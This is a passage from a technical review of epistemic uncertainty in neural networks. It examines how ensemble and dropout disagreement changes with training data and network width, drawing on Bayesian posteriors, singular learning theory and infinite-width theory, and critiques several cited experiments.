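In their other test, they trained a two-layer version of GPT-2, a transformer language model, to add two numbers modulo 97. They used dropout and trained on between 5% and 90% of the possible problems. As the training set grew, all the uncertainty scores fell roughly as power laws, except for a slight rise at the largest size, which they attribute to convergence and the limits of dropout. The pattern became clear only after long training. They suggest a link to grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and learns the general rule much later.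 If so, uncertainty depends on the amount of training as well as the amount of data.

Each modular addition problem has one correct answer, so the task has no aleatoric uncertainty. Any uncertainty that the formula classified as aleatoric in this experiment was epistemic uncertainty shared by the dropout samples.

Elsharkawy, Hooberman and Kahn (2025) make a different comparison with 1/n in *Uncertainty Quantification From Scaling Laws in Deep Neural Networks*. At each training-set size n, they trained 150 small networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The tasks were classifying handwritten digits and CIFAR photographs, and estimating a particle's energy from detector readings. The mean test loss and its standard deviation across networks both fell as power laws, and their ratio became roughly constant at large n.

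They find the same constant ratio in the theory of infinitely wide networks, and explain it by showing that both quantities depend on one matrix computed from the training inputs. On this account, the variation between networks falls at the same rate as the loss, and there is no reason to expect that rate to be 1/n. However, they measure how much the average loss varies between networks, and two networks with the same average loss can still disagree about individual inputs.

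### When disagreement stays flat or rises

Disagreement among dropout samples rose with more data when Rosso and colleagues combined dropout with sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, this training method estimates which nearby weights have the highest loss and lowers the loss there. This steers the network toward flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Rosso and colleagues suggest that these regions contain a greater variety of functions, so the dropout samples differ more. More photographs can hardly have increased the networks' epistemic uncertainty, so the disagreement must partly reflect where in weight space the training ended.

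The optimizer also matters in more ordinary cases. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the uncertainty curve had a different shape when the learning rate gradually declined than when it stayed fixed over a longer run. On ImageNet-32, Rosso and colleagues replotted the results without the smallest subset to show the trend at large n more clearly, which suggests that a single power law did not fit all the points. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, also found that disagreement in ensembles trained on little CIFAR-10 data neither rose nor fell steadily as n grew.

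Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, to answer science questions and to recognize duplicate questions, and found that uncertainty stayed flat as the fine-tuning data grew. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the frozen network, and applied the Laplace approximation to those. They attribute the flat curves to pretraining, which used so much text that the fine-tuning data make no visible difference.

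The Phi-2 curves may also be flat because the prior was too narrow for the data to matter. According to the formula for the slope, the epistemic term stays flat as long as the prior precision 1/τ² is much larger than ns²/σ², the information from the data. With a prior precision of 1 million and one unit of information per example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples reduces the variance by less than 1%. Repeating the experiment with a much wider prior would help decide between the two explanations.

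On CIFAR, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it had for Wimmer and colleagues, even though the test images stayed the same. The estimate probably includes epistemic uncertainty that the sampled networks share, so the disagreement curve misses some of the reduction in epistemic uncertainty from the extra images.

On ImageNet-32, the aleatoric estimate did not fall as training data grew, which Rosso and colleagues attribute to noise inherent in the images. They may be right, since many of the 1,000 classes are hard to tell apart at 32×32 pixels. But the estimate would also stay flat if the network were too small for the task.

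### Larger networks

Rosso and colleagues also ran a smaller set of experiments that varied the number of parameters, and they call the ResNet experiments preliminary. One of their methods was IVON, a form of variational inference that fits a Gaussian over the weights during training.

| Networks | Method | Disagreement as P grows |
|---|---|---|
| ResNets, 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters | IVON | rises |
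| The same ResNets | dropout | roughly flat |
| Vision transformers | dropout | falls slowly, with exponents smaller than 0.2 in size |

They expected epistemic uncertainty to rise with network size, since a larger network can represent more functions that fit the same data. They attribute the flat dropout result to the many additional weight settings that are rearrangements and leave the function unchanged. For the transformers, they propose that larger models learn smoother and more stable features, which makes the dropout samples more alike.

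The first two rows use the same architectures and dataset, so redundancy cannot be the whole explanation, because it would affect IVON as well. The difference must come from the two methods and how the networks were trained with each. The IVON settings also look doubtful. The paper lists an effective sample size of 1,281,167, the number of training images in ImageNet, for an experiment on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. This setting controls the width of the Gaussian. If the experiment used the listed value, the variance of the weights was about 26 times smaller than it should have been for CIFAR-10. This experiment is not enough to conclude that larger networks have more epistemic uncertainty.

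### Is the remaining uncertainty negligible?

Rosso and colleagues conclude that deep learning typically doesn't have enough data to make epistemic uncertainty negligible. They are arguing against people who see no need for Bayesian methods when data are plentiful. Their conclusion also contradicts Kendall and Gal's view that large image datasets had already removed most of this uncertainty.

Their experiments support the conclusion for networks trained from scratch on tens of thousands of images. But disagreement was usually smaller than the estimated aleatoric uncertainty, and whether it is negligible depends on the precision a user needs. In the experiment closest to current practice, which used Phi-2, they found no trend that one could extrapolate.

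Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that these curves are scaling laws for only the visible part of epistemic uncertainty. They split the average reducible loss of an ensemble's members into a visible and an invisible part. The visible part is the spread, the amount by which pooling the predictions lowers the loss. The invisible part is the reducible loss that remains after pooling, including errors that all the members share. In the straight-line example, almost all of the error at x = 1 is invisible.

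The mutual information that Rosso and colleagues plot, I(Y; member), nearly equals the spread when the members' predictions are close together. The spread cannot exceed the members' average reducible loss, because no pooled prediction can have an expected loss below the irreducible loss. Where the networks still disagree substantially, they must therefore have at least about that much left to learn on average, so the objection strengthens the main conclusion of Rosso and colleagues. It also means that their exponents do not measure how fast ignorance disappears, and that a curve close to zero would not show that the networks had learned everything they could.

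One could measure how far the two rates differ using the artificial image datasets of Khorasani and colleagues, where the true probabilities are known. This would mean training ensembles on larger and larger samples and plotting their disagreement and reducible error on the same graph.

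## Why does the Bayesian posterior over weights not narrow to a point?

In the regression example, more data narrowed the posterior over the slope toward a single value. The posterior over a neural network's weights does not narrow to a point, because many settings of the weights make exactly the same predictions and no amount of data can distinguish between them. Its width is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the predictions are. That uncertainty depends on whether the settings that fit the training data also make the same predictions on new inputs.

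### Many weights, one function

Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, define a symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every possible input. Ordinary networks have several kinds, along with a related form of redundancy:

- **Permutation:** swapping hidden units changes nothing, and a layer of 16 units has about 21 trillion orderings.
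- **Rescaling:** the common activation function ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by some c > 0 and dividing its outgoing weights by c therefore changes nothing.
- **Sign flips:** if the activation function is odd, like tanh, or if there is none, reversing the sign of all of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights has no effect.
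- **Redundant units:** if a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two units are copies, outgoing weight can move from one to the other as long as the sum stays the same.

Permuting hidden units or flipping the signs of their weights only creates copies of the posterior's peaks, and each copy could still narrow to a point. Rescaling and redundancy let the weights change continuously without changing the fit to the data, so they spread a peak into a curve or surface.

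The prior limits how far rescaling can go. Suppose a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1. Rescaling by c = 10 turns them into 10 and 0.1, which raises their sum of squares from 2 to about 100. Under a Gaussian prior with variance 1, this lowers the density by a factor of about e⁴⁹. Because this limit comes from the prior, it does not tighten as data accumulate. Weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squares, should push a network toward the setting with the smallest sum. Laurent and colleagues calculated that setting for some small trained image classifiers and found that none had reached it.

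Spare units give a network freedom that a Gaussian prior does not limit. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Sommer and colleagues, 2026) shows how to split one ReLU unit into several. Each copy gets a share ρ, with the shares summing to 1, and its incoming and outgoing weights are the original's multiplied by √ρ. The copies' outputs then add up to the original output, and their squared weights add up to the original sum of squares, so every way of dividing the shares has the same fit and the same prior density.

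### A linear network with spare weights

Kobialka and colleagues begin with a network simple enough to solve:

f(x) = Σ w₁,ₘ w₂,ₘ x

A network with one input, one output, M hidden units, and no biases or activation function can represent only a straight line through the origin. The line's slope is β = Σ w₁,ₘ w₂,ₘ, so the network uses 2M weights to encode one number.

In an example from Kobialka and colleagues, the data follow y = x + ε, with a noise variance of 0.1. With 1,000 inputs of unit variance, the slope has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/1,000) = 0.01 by the regression formula. They give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance τ², and show that even after the data have fixed the slope, each weight still has mean zero and a variance close to τ². The two weights of each unit have a covariance of β/M, because their products must add up to the slope β across the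 M units, and the units are interchangeable.

With τ² = 1 and a true slope of 1, the values are:

| Hidden units | Slope's standard deviation before the data | After the data | Variance of each weight after the data | Correlation of a unit's two weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

(Kobialka and colleagues state that the variance approaches τ² at the rate 1/M². A direct calculation, used for the table, gives the slower rate 1/M.)

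With 100 hidden units, the data make the slope a thousand times more certain but leave each weight almost exactly as uncertain as before. The network's information about the slope is in the correlations between each unit's two weights. Each correlation is only about 0.01, but the 100 products of these weights average 0.01 and add up to the correct slope of 1. Drawing every weight separately from its own posterior would ignore these correlations and give a slope with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the same as without any data.

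The example shows a weakness of variational methods that treat the weights as independent. They must either concentrate on one small region of weight space or lose information from the data about the slope. Kobialka and colleagues cite earlier findings that the predictions of wide networks fitted this way can fail to reflect the training data.

### What happens in ReLU networks

For networks in general, Kobialka and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the network's training outputs with respect to its weights. For a regression with noise variance σ², the precision of the Gaussian is

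JᵀJ/σ² + I/τ²

where I is the identity matrix. Along any direction v in weight space with Jv = 0, the first term vanishes and the variance stays at τ². J has one row for each training output, so a network with more weights than training outputs must have such directions. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with ten outputs per image, the same count shows that the data leave at least 95% of the directions in weight space unconstrained, to a first approximation.

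To check the theory, Kobialka and colleagues drew far more samples than earlier work had. For a network with four hidden layers of 16 ReLU units, fitted to measurements of airfoils, they drew 10 million samples from 10,000 independent chains, which are sequences in which each sample starts from the one before. They drew another 8 million from 8,000 chains for a similar network on a classification task. Weights in the middle layers had distributions that closely matched the prior. In the first and last layers, the distributions were narrow or had several peaks, which they attribute partly to bias terms, the constants added to each unit's input. They also found strong correlations among the weights, so the data had affected the posterior even where the distributions of individual weights resembled the prior.

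Estimating the predictions took far fewer samples than estimating the weights. Averaging over more chains improved the test loss quickly up to 10 or 20 chains and only slowly after that. On the classification task, a single chain had a test loss of 0.154 nats, compared with 0.292 for a deep ensemble of 8,000 networks. The test set had only about 70 examples, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The networks were also small, with around a thousand weights. The experiments with larger convolutional networks used fewer samples, and much of the theory covers only networks with one hidden layer.

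### Singular learning theory

The 1/n rule assumes identifiable weights, a condition that can be stated using the Fisher information matrix F. After a small step v in weight space, the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately ½vᵀFv. *The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model regular at a given setting of its weights if ½vᵀFv is positive for every nonzero v, and singular otherwise. Neural networks of virtually any architecture are singular. For example, moving the weights along a symmetry leaves the predictions unchanged, so ½vᵀFv is zero in that direction.

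Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for such models. Its central quantity is the volume of weight space that fits almost perfectly. Let K(w) be the excess loss of the weights w over the best possible loss, and V(ε) the volume where K(w) is at most ε. As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m, a whole number, is its multiplicity. For a regular model with P parameters, λ is P/2. For a singular one it is at most P/2 and often much less.

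Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates this with the loss K(a, b) = a²b², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. Up to a constant factor, this is the excess loss of the linear network with one hidden unit when the true slope is zero. Compare it with the regular loss a² + b², for weights between −1 and 1:

| Tolerance ε | Share of weights within ε for a² + b² | For a²b² |
|---|---|---|
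| 10⁻⁴ | 0.008% | 5.6% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00008% | 0.8% |

Tightening the tolerance by a factor of 100 removes 99% of the acceptable weights in the regular case, where the learning coefficient is 1, and 86% in the singular case, where it is ½.

Watanabe proved that the Bayesian prediction, which averages over the posterior, has an expected excess loss of approximately λ/n when the number of examples n is large. In the linear network with 100 hidden units and a true slope of 1, λ is ½ because only one direction in weight space changes the slope. With 1,000 examples, the expected excess loss is therefore 0.0005 nats, the same as for ordinary regression with one parameter. If λ were half the number of weights, as in a regular model, the network's 200 weights would give 0.1 nats.

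The theorem requires that the network can represent the true distribution exactly and that some smoothness conditions hold. In language-model scaling laws, the data term falls roughly as n^−0.3, far more slowly than the theorem's 1/n. Whatever explains the slower rate, current language models are not in the regime the theorem describes.

### Where the posterior gathers

As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates unevenly around the set of optimal weights. The log of a region's posterior mass is −nL − λ ln n, up to a constant shared by all regions and some slowly varying terms, where n is the number of data points, L is the lowest loss in the region and λ is its local learning coefficient. If two regions fit equally well and their coefficients are 10 and 12, the first region's mass grows by a factor of 100 relative to the second's each time the data grow tenfold. In the long run, nearly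 all the mass lies near the optimal weights with the smallest λ, which are the most degenerate.

The same expression also implies that more data can move the posterior from one region to another. Suppose a region has a loss 0.001 nats above that of the best region but a λ smaller by 5. The posterior favors it while its advantage from the smaller λ, 5 ln n, exceeds its loss penalty, 0.001n, which holds until n reaches about 54,500. Near that point the posterior is divided between the two regions. If they predict differently on some rare kind of input, disagreement between posterior samples on those inputs will rise with more data before it falls.

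In practice, λ has to be estimated. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested a method that samples weights near a trained solution and measures how much the loss rises on average. The estimates matched the known values for deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters. As of their paper, nobody had calculated an exact value for any deep nonlinear network, so estimates for those networks could not be checked in the same way.

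### Does gradient descent make the same choice?

Watanabe's result concerns an average over the posterior, while gradient descent returns one setting of the weights. Levine describes the theory as exact for Bayesian learning and its relevance to gradient descent as an open problem. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) likewise states that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its link to the stages seen in ordinary training is a conjecture.

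Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, offers a possible mechanism. He studies gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction and a very small learning rate, starting from weights that already fit the training data perfectly. For example, the loss a⁴b² is zero along both axes, but it rises more gently on either side of the line a = 0, where λ is ¼, than on either side of b = 0, where λ is ½. According to a heuristic calculation, weights that start on the line b = 0 drift on average toward the crossing point, with a strength proportional to 2/|a|, which grows without limit as they approach. Once they reach the crossing, they stay on the line a = 0, the more degenerate of the two.

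Larsson derives a general version of this picture but does not prove that the noisy process converges to it. The noise in ordinary training also differs between directions, and the theorem excludes activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU. The theorem also concerns the loss on a fixed training set, whereas Watanabe's λ is a property of the expected loss on new data. For now, singular learning theory explains why a posterior can stay wide without harming predictions, and gives some reason to expect training to drift toward degenerate solutions. It doesn't predict how fast a trained network's error or an ensemble's disagreement should fall.

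### Do the predictions narrow?

Symmetries leave the predictions unchanged on every input, but moving along a direction with Jv = 0 is guaranteed to preserve only the predictions on the training inputs. Two networks could fit the training data equally well and still disagree on other inputs, so this kind of weight uncertainty matters to users.

Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, found a way to study it without sampling. They give the output weights of a network a Gaussian prior, but allow the inner weights only a finite list of settings, Θ₁ to Θ_J. For any one of these, the hidden units compute fixed features and the rest is linear regression, which has an exact solution. The full prediction is then a mixture of Gaussians:

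p(y | x, D) = Σ P(Θⱼ | D) · N(y; μⱼ(x), vⱼ(x))

The sum runs over the J settings, and μⱼ(x) and vⱼ(x) are the mean and variance from the regression for setting j. The weight of setting j in the mixture, P(Θⱼ | D), is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the training outputs under that setting, averaged over the prior for the output weights.

The variance of a mixture is the average of the components' variances plus the variance of their means. If two equally probable weight settings predict 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, the full prediction has a standard deviation of 1.02, so relying on just one setting would understate the uncertainty.

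In their first experiment, Fisher and Marzouk drew 200,000 settings from a Gaussian for a network with one hidden layer. They varied the input dimension d from 10 to 1,000, and the number of examples n and the width M from d/2 to 2d. With d = 10, up to 98% of the settings had a non-negligible weight in the mixture. Many mixtures had several separate peaks. In larger networks with n close to M, a single setting often dominated the mixture.

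The predictive variance in this experiment tended to fall as n grew, even when d and M grew in proportion. Fisher and Marzouk suspect that this is an artifact. A network with d = 100 and M = 170 has 17,000 inner weights, and 200,000 random points cover almost none of a 17,000-dimensional space. One weight setting may dominate only because the sample includes no others that fit the data comparably well.

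They therefore constructed weight settings that fit well. They calculated which hidden activations would give the training outputs the highest probability, using a formula they conjecture is correct for ReLU, and then looked for different inner weights that would produce equally good activations. Several kinds of change do this without using the permutation or rescaling symmetries. For example, ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so a unit that is off for some training input can receive any negative value for that input without changing its output. Combining ten variants of each of three such changes gave 1,000 settings with identical fit.

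These settings made clearly different predictions at new inputs. When n, M and d grew in fixed proportion, the predictive variance did not shrink, and according to Fisher and Marzouk's summary of the results for n/d = 0.7, it increased. They conclude that the prior may always influence overparameterised Bayesian networks.

The construction proves that very different solutions exist, but it has limits as a model of the posterior:

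- The prior puts all its mass on weights built from the training outputs. One by one, these weights resemble draws from a Gaussian, but Fisher and Marzouk did not compare the correlations among them.
- All 1,000 settings count equally. Under a continuous prior, each would count in proportion to the volume of similar weights around it, and singular learning theory shows how much that volume can vary between solutions with the same fit.
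- The number of parameters grows roughly as n². Going from d = 100, n = 70 and M = 170 to twice those sizes raises the number of parameters per example from 245 to 488. The Chinchilla rule for language models keeps that ratio constant.
- The paper describes the training outputs only as having unit variance, and names no function linking them to the inputs. If they were random, there was nothing to learn about new inputs and no reason for the predictions to settle.

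The result shows that a dataset can grow without making predictions more certain if the network grows fast enough and the prior favors weights of this kind. It is therefore consistent with the studies in which a fixed network's uncertainty fell as its dataset grew.

### Evidence from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

The best direct study of a realistic network's posterior is *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021). They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a text classifier for IMDB film reviews. They computed gradients on the whole training set, because estimating them from small batches biases the samples. The CIFAR-10 run used 512 specialized processors and as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the data.

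Three chains were run from different starting points and compared using a statistic called R̂, which is roughly the variance of the samples pooled from all chains divided by the average variance within a chain. A value near 1 means that each chain covers the same range as all of them together.

R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB. Most values for the weights were also small, but some were very large. The chains therefore sampled different regions of weight space but covered almost the same range of predictions, as expected if much of the difference between regions comes from symmetries and redundancy. Izmailov and colleagues also argue that the prior largely sets the scale of the posterior in large networks, which agrees with later results from Kobialka and colleagues.

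The predictions had not narrowed to a point either. On some CIFAR-10 test images, the probability given to the correct label moved back and forth between nearly 1 and nearly 0 within a single chain. A chain is very unlikely to jump between isolated peaks, so Izmailov and colleagues infer that the posterior contains connected regions in which networks make quite different predictions. A Gaussian around one solution would miss most of that variety. Averaging these varied predictions gave better results than a deep ensemble of 50 networks on ordinary test images, but worse results on corrupted ones.

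R̂ cannot detect a region that none of the three chains visited, so the true range of predictions may be even wider. The CIFAR-10 run also used a single training set of 40,960 images. It shows that a realistic network's predictions can remain quite uncertain with that much data, but how quickly the uncertainty would shrink with more data is unknown.

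## Why do larger networks disagree less with each other?

In most ordinary ensembles, larger networks disagree less with each other, even though they can represent more functions that fit the same data and so have more ways to disagree. This is partly because wider networks (those with more units per layer) perform better and depend less on their random starting weights. But disagreement can also fall without the networks having learned anything more.

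The expectation is correct for Bayesian linear regression, as Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*. With P uncorrelated features of unit size instead of one, the average epistemic variance of a prediction is P times as large:

P / (1/τ² + n/σ²)

With 1,000 examples, and prior variance τ² and noise variance σ² both equal to 1, increasing the number of features from 10 to 100 raises epistemic uncertainty from 0.01 to 0.1. The paper proposes two principles, that any good measure of epistemic uncertainty should fall as the data grow and that it should rise as the model grows. The paper gives no general proof of the second. Its closest result compares a large model with a weighted average of the smaller models inside it, a comparison the paper concedes is of little practical interest.

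### The uncertainty hole

In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath trained networks with two hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, varying the width and the number of training images. They measured disagreement in ensembles of ten networks and in single networks with dropout. On MNIST, disagreement fell as the training set grew, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider.

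On CIFAR-10, disagreement was highest along a diagonal from narrow networks trained on few images to wide networks trained on many. Wide networks trained on few images had very little disagreement, although the most uncertainty was expected there. This region is called the "hole". It could not be detected from accuracy, since wider networks were somewhat more accurate for any given training set.

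Disagreement also followed an unexpected pattern in an ensemble of ten ResNet-18s trained on small subsets of CIFAR-10, rising with the number of training images up to about 1,000 and then falling. With large training sets, the networks disagreed more about the images the ensemble misclassified than about those it got right. With very small ones there was little difference, so disagreement was almost no help in identifying errors.

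Short training may explain part of the hole. The CIFAR-10 networks in the grid all made 200 passes through their data, so those trained on very few images took far fewer training steps. If these networks started with similar probabilities for all ten classes and training changed those probabilities little, their predictions would all remain close to uniform and so differ little from each other. High predictive entropy in this region would support that explanation.

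Fellaji and Pennerath also tested the networks on unfamiliar images: pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) for the MNIST networks, and photographs of house numbers (SVHN) for the CIFAR-10 networks. The MNIST networks always disagreed more about the unfamiliar images, although in ensembles the gap shrank as the networks got wider. The CIFAR-10 networks disagreed *less* about house numbers than about familiar photographs, both in the hole and when narrow networks were trained on many images. In both regions, using disagreement to pick out house numbers worked worse than guessing, so the problem is not limited to large networks.

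### Training networks to disagree

Fellaji and colleagues repeated the experiment on three datasets and found the same effect of width. They attribute the results to ensembles approximating the posterior poorly. They prove that mutual information computed with an exact posterior cannot rise on average as independent data are added, so they conclude that the measure itself is not the problem.

But this theorem averages over data drawn from the model's own predictions. If the model's assumptions are wrong, real data can differ from those predictions and make even an exact posterior more uncertain. The theorem also doesn't address model size. Poor approximation is still a plausible cause, since the predictive variance in Fisher and Marzouk's exact calculations did not shrink when the network grew along with the data.

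Their remedy is a "conflictual loss". Each of the ten networks in an ensemble is biased toward a different class c by the loss

L = −Σ [log q(y) + λ log q(c)]

where the sum runs over the training examples. They set λ to 0.05, which is like adding one fake example of class c for every 20 real ones.

The table compares this ensemble with an ordinary one. The detection scores are averages over all network and dataset sizes. For unfamiliar images, the score is the chance that the ensemble disagrees more about a random unfamiliar image than about a random familiar one. For errors, it is the chance that the ensemble disagrees more about a random misclassified image than about a random correctly classified one. Guessing would score 0.5 on either.

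| | Ensemble | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often a smaller network means less disagreement | ordinary | 0% | 17% | 15% |
| | conflictual | 96% | 98% | 100% |
| Detecting unfamiliar images | ordinary | 0.883 | 0.772 | 0.691 |
| | conflictual | 0.862 | 0.782 | 0.742 |
| Detecting its own errors | ordinary | 0.934 | 0.826 | 0.748 |
| | conflictual | 0.932 | 0.782 | 0.741 |

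The conflictual ensemble satisfies both principles almost perfectly and is slightly more accurate on all three datasets. But disagreement among its members is no better for detecting errors, and is clearly worse on SVHN.

Some of the disagreement is also built into the training method. The number of fake examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones, so the real data never outweigh them. If the correct label is certain and the networks minimize the loss exactly, a network biased toward a wrong class gives the correct label a probability of 1/1.05 = 0.952 and its own class 0.048. Ten networks, each biased toward a different class, then have a disagreement of 0.1 nats, which more data would not reduce.

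### Ensembles of ensembles

Kirsch explains the effect of width by analogy with an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose someone trains many networks, divides them into equal groups and treats each group's average prediction as a single model. The chain rule for mutual information gives

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within groups

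As the groups grow, each group's average approaches the average over all the networks that training could produce. Disagreement within each group approaches the total disagreement among those networks, so disagreement between the groups' averages approaches zero.

For example, suppose half of all training runs produce a network that predicts (0.9, 0.1) and half produce one that predicts (0.1, 0.9). One of these is the truth, with even odds on which. With many random groups, the values in nats are:

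| Networks per group | Disagreement between groups | Disagreement within groups | Reducible error of one group's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0.335 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.365 | 0.37 |

The reducible error falls at first because averaging improves the predictions. It stops falling at 0.368 because averaging cannot determine which kind of network is right. Disagreement between groups keeps falling to zero, so someone who looked only at disagreement would wrongly conclude that no reducible error remained.

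Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, grouped in seven ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. (The classifiers are Wide-ResNet-28-1s according to the paper's text, but ResNet-50s according to a caption.) As the groups grew, they disagreed less with each other about images of house numbers, and their disagreement slowly became less useful for telling those images from CIFAR-10 images. The 24 networks were the same throughout, so what they had learned cannot have changed.

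Part of that drop comes from having fewer groups. When disagreement is small, an estimate from S groups averages about 1 − 1/S of the true value, which is 96% for 24 groups and 50% for two. Averaging causes most of the drop, reducing disagreement by a factor of about 12 in groups of 12.

Kirsch also found the effect in random forests, which average many decision trees, so it is not specific to neural networks. This distinguishes it from feature collapse, in which a network gives different inputs nearly the same internal features.

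### Is a wide network an ensemble?

Kirsch hypothesizes that wide networks average internally. Each unit sums signals from many units in the previous layer, which might work like pooling the predictions of many smaller networks. If so, each wide network in an ensemble would itself act like an ensemble.

To test the effect of width, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST. The narrowest had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many.

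| Width | Disagreement on MNIST | Disagreement on Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy on MNIST | Detecting Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.040 | 0.228 | 98.0% | 0.824 |
| ×8 | 0.018 | 0.162 | 98.5% | 0.842 |
| ×128 | 0.010 | 0.110 | 98.5% | 0.848 |

Disagreement fell by three-quarters on digits but only by half on clothing. The ratio of disagreement on clothing to disagreement on digits therefore rose, and detection improved slightly. Someone who kept a threshold chosen for the narrow networks would probably miss more of the clothing, but disagreement still ranked the images well.

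Accuracy hardly changed, so the wide networks may not have learned much more than the narrow ones. Log loss would be a better test, but the paper's log loss figures cannot be averages over the digits. The paper lists 7 × 10⁻⁸ for the widest ensemble, which misclassifies 1.5% of the digits. The correct label of a misclassified digit has a predicted probability of at most one half, so the average loss must be at least 0.010 nats.

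Kirsch then searched for smaller networks inside a single network with 64 times the base width. He left the weights unchanged and trained ten masks, each of which selects some of the rows and columns of every weight matrix. The training objective favored masks that kept the training loss low and differed from one another. The ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width.

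This method gets a disagreement score from one trained network, but it is weak evidence that the network had been averaging these parts. The search rewarded sub-networks that differed from each other, and a network this wide contains an enormous number to choose from. Separately trained networks of this width also disagreed little already, so matching their disagreement does not restore the disagreement lost by widening. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it.

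Kirsch also split pretrained image classifiers into ensembles by removing the step that averages over the image and treating the predictions from different regions as ensemble members. The results were mixed. Each member's prediction is based on a different region, so the members may disagree because the regions differ.

### Do infinitely wide networks agree?

Kirsch connects the hypothesis to the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes networks in the limit of infinite width. Kirsch says that disagreement vanishes in this limit because all networks with the same architecture converge to the same function, whatever their starting weights, but the theory does not predict this.

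The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the output at x. In the limit, it is the same for every random start and stays constant during training. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, used this to calculate the output after training with squared loss:

f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)]

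X and Y are the training inputs and labels, and f₀ is the network's random function before training. All networks share the first term. The term in brackets is zero on the training inputs, but at other inputs it depends on the starting weights.

Suppose there is one training input, X, and f₀ has variance 1 at both X and the test input x, with correlation 0.5 between the two values. Suppose also that training changes the output at x half as much as at X. The bracket is then f₀(x) − 0.5 f₀(X), which has variance 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. Training has removed a quarter of the original variance, and making the network wider will not remove the rest.

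Lee and colleagues checked the formula by training 100 networks, with three hidden layers of 8,192 units each, on 128 examples. The mean and variance of the networks' outputs closely matched the formula's predictions.

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, compared this variance with exact Bayesian inference for data without noise. An infinitely wide ensemble does not generally sample from a Bayesian posterior. But its variance is at least as large as that of the exact posterior whose prior is the distribution of f₀. By that standard, infinite width does not make an ensemble overconfident. (Adding a suitable fixed random function to each network turns the ensemble into samples from a different posterior, with a variance at least as large again.)

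Kirsch's conclusion does hold in another infinite-width limit, where the output is scaled differently. A sum of w independent random terms of size 1 has a standard deviation of √w. The kernel limit divides the sum by √w, so the random starting output stays around 1 at any width. Dividing by w instead shrinks it to around 1/√w, or 0.01 for 10,000 units. These networks have to change their internal features substantially to fit the data, so researchers call this the feature-learning limit.

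Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained networks of this kind in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, mostly showing them each example once or a few times. As width increased, predictions on individual test examples approached those of the widest network, and the variance between random starts fell in inverse proportion to width. Networks behaved almost as if they were infinitely wide from a width of about 128 on CIFAR-5m (5 million small images), about 512 on ImageNet and about 4,000 on a collection of Wikipedia text.

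On the harder tasks, differences between widths grew during training. Many passes over the same data also increased them. When half the labels in a set of 50,000 images were wrong, the variance between networks with different random starts was much larger, and some ensembles of narrow networks outperformed ensembles of wide ones. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments on disagreement also used at least 100 passes over small datasets, so the feature-learning limit may describe them poorly.

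### Better networks or shared errors?

Larger networks may disagree less because they have learned more or because they share more of their errors. Vyas and colleagues provide evidence that wider networks do learn more. When each example appeared only once or a few times in training, a single wide network had a lower loss than a large ensemble of narrow ones. A large ensemble averages away the errors that come from random initialization, so the remaining gap is error that the narrow networks share and the wide network avoids. This shared error was much larger than the error from random initialization, so a drop in disagreement would understate how much wider networks had improved.

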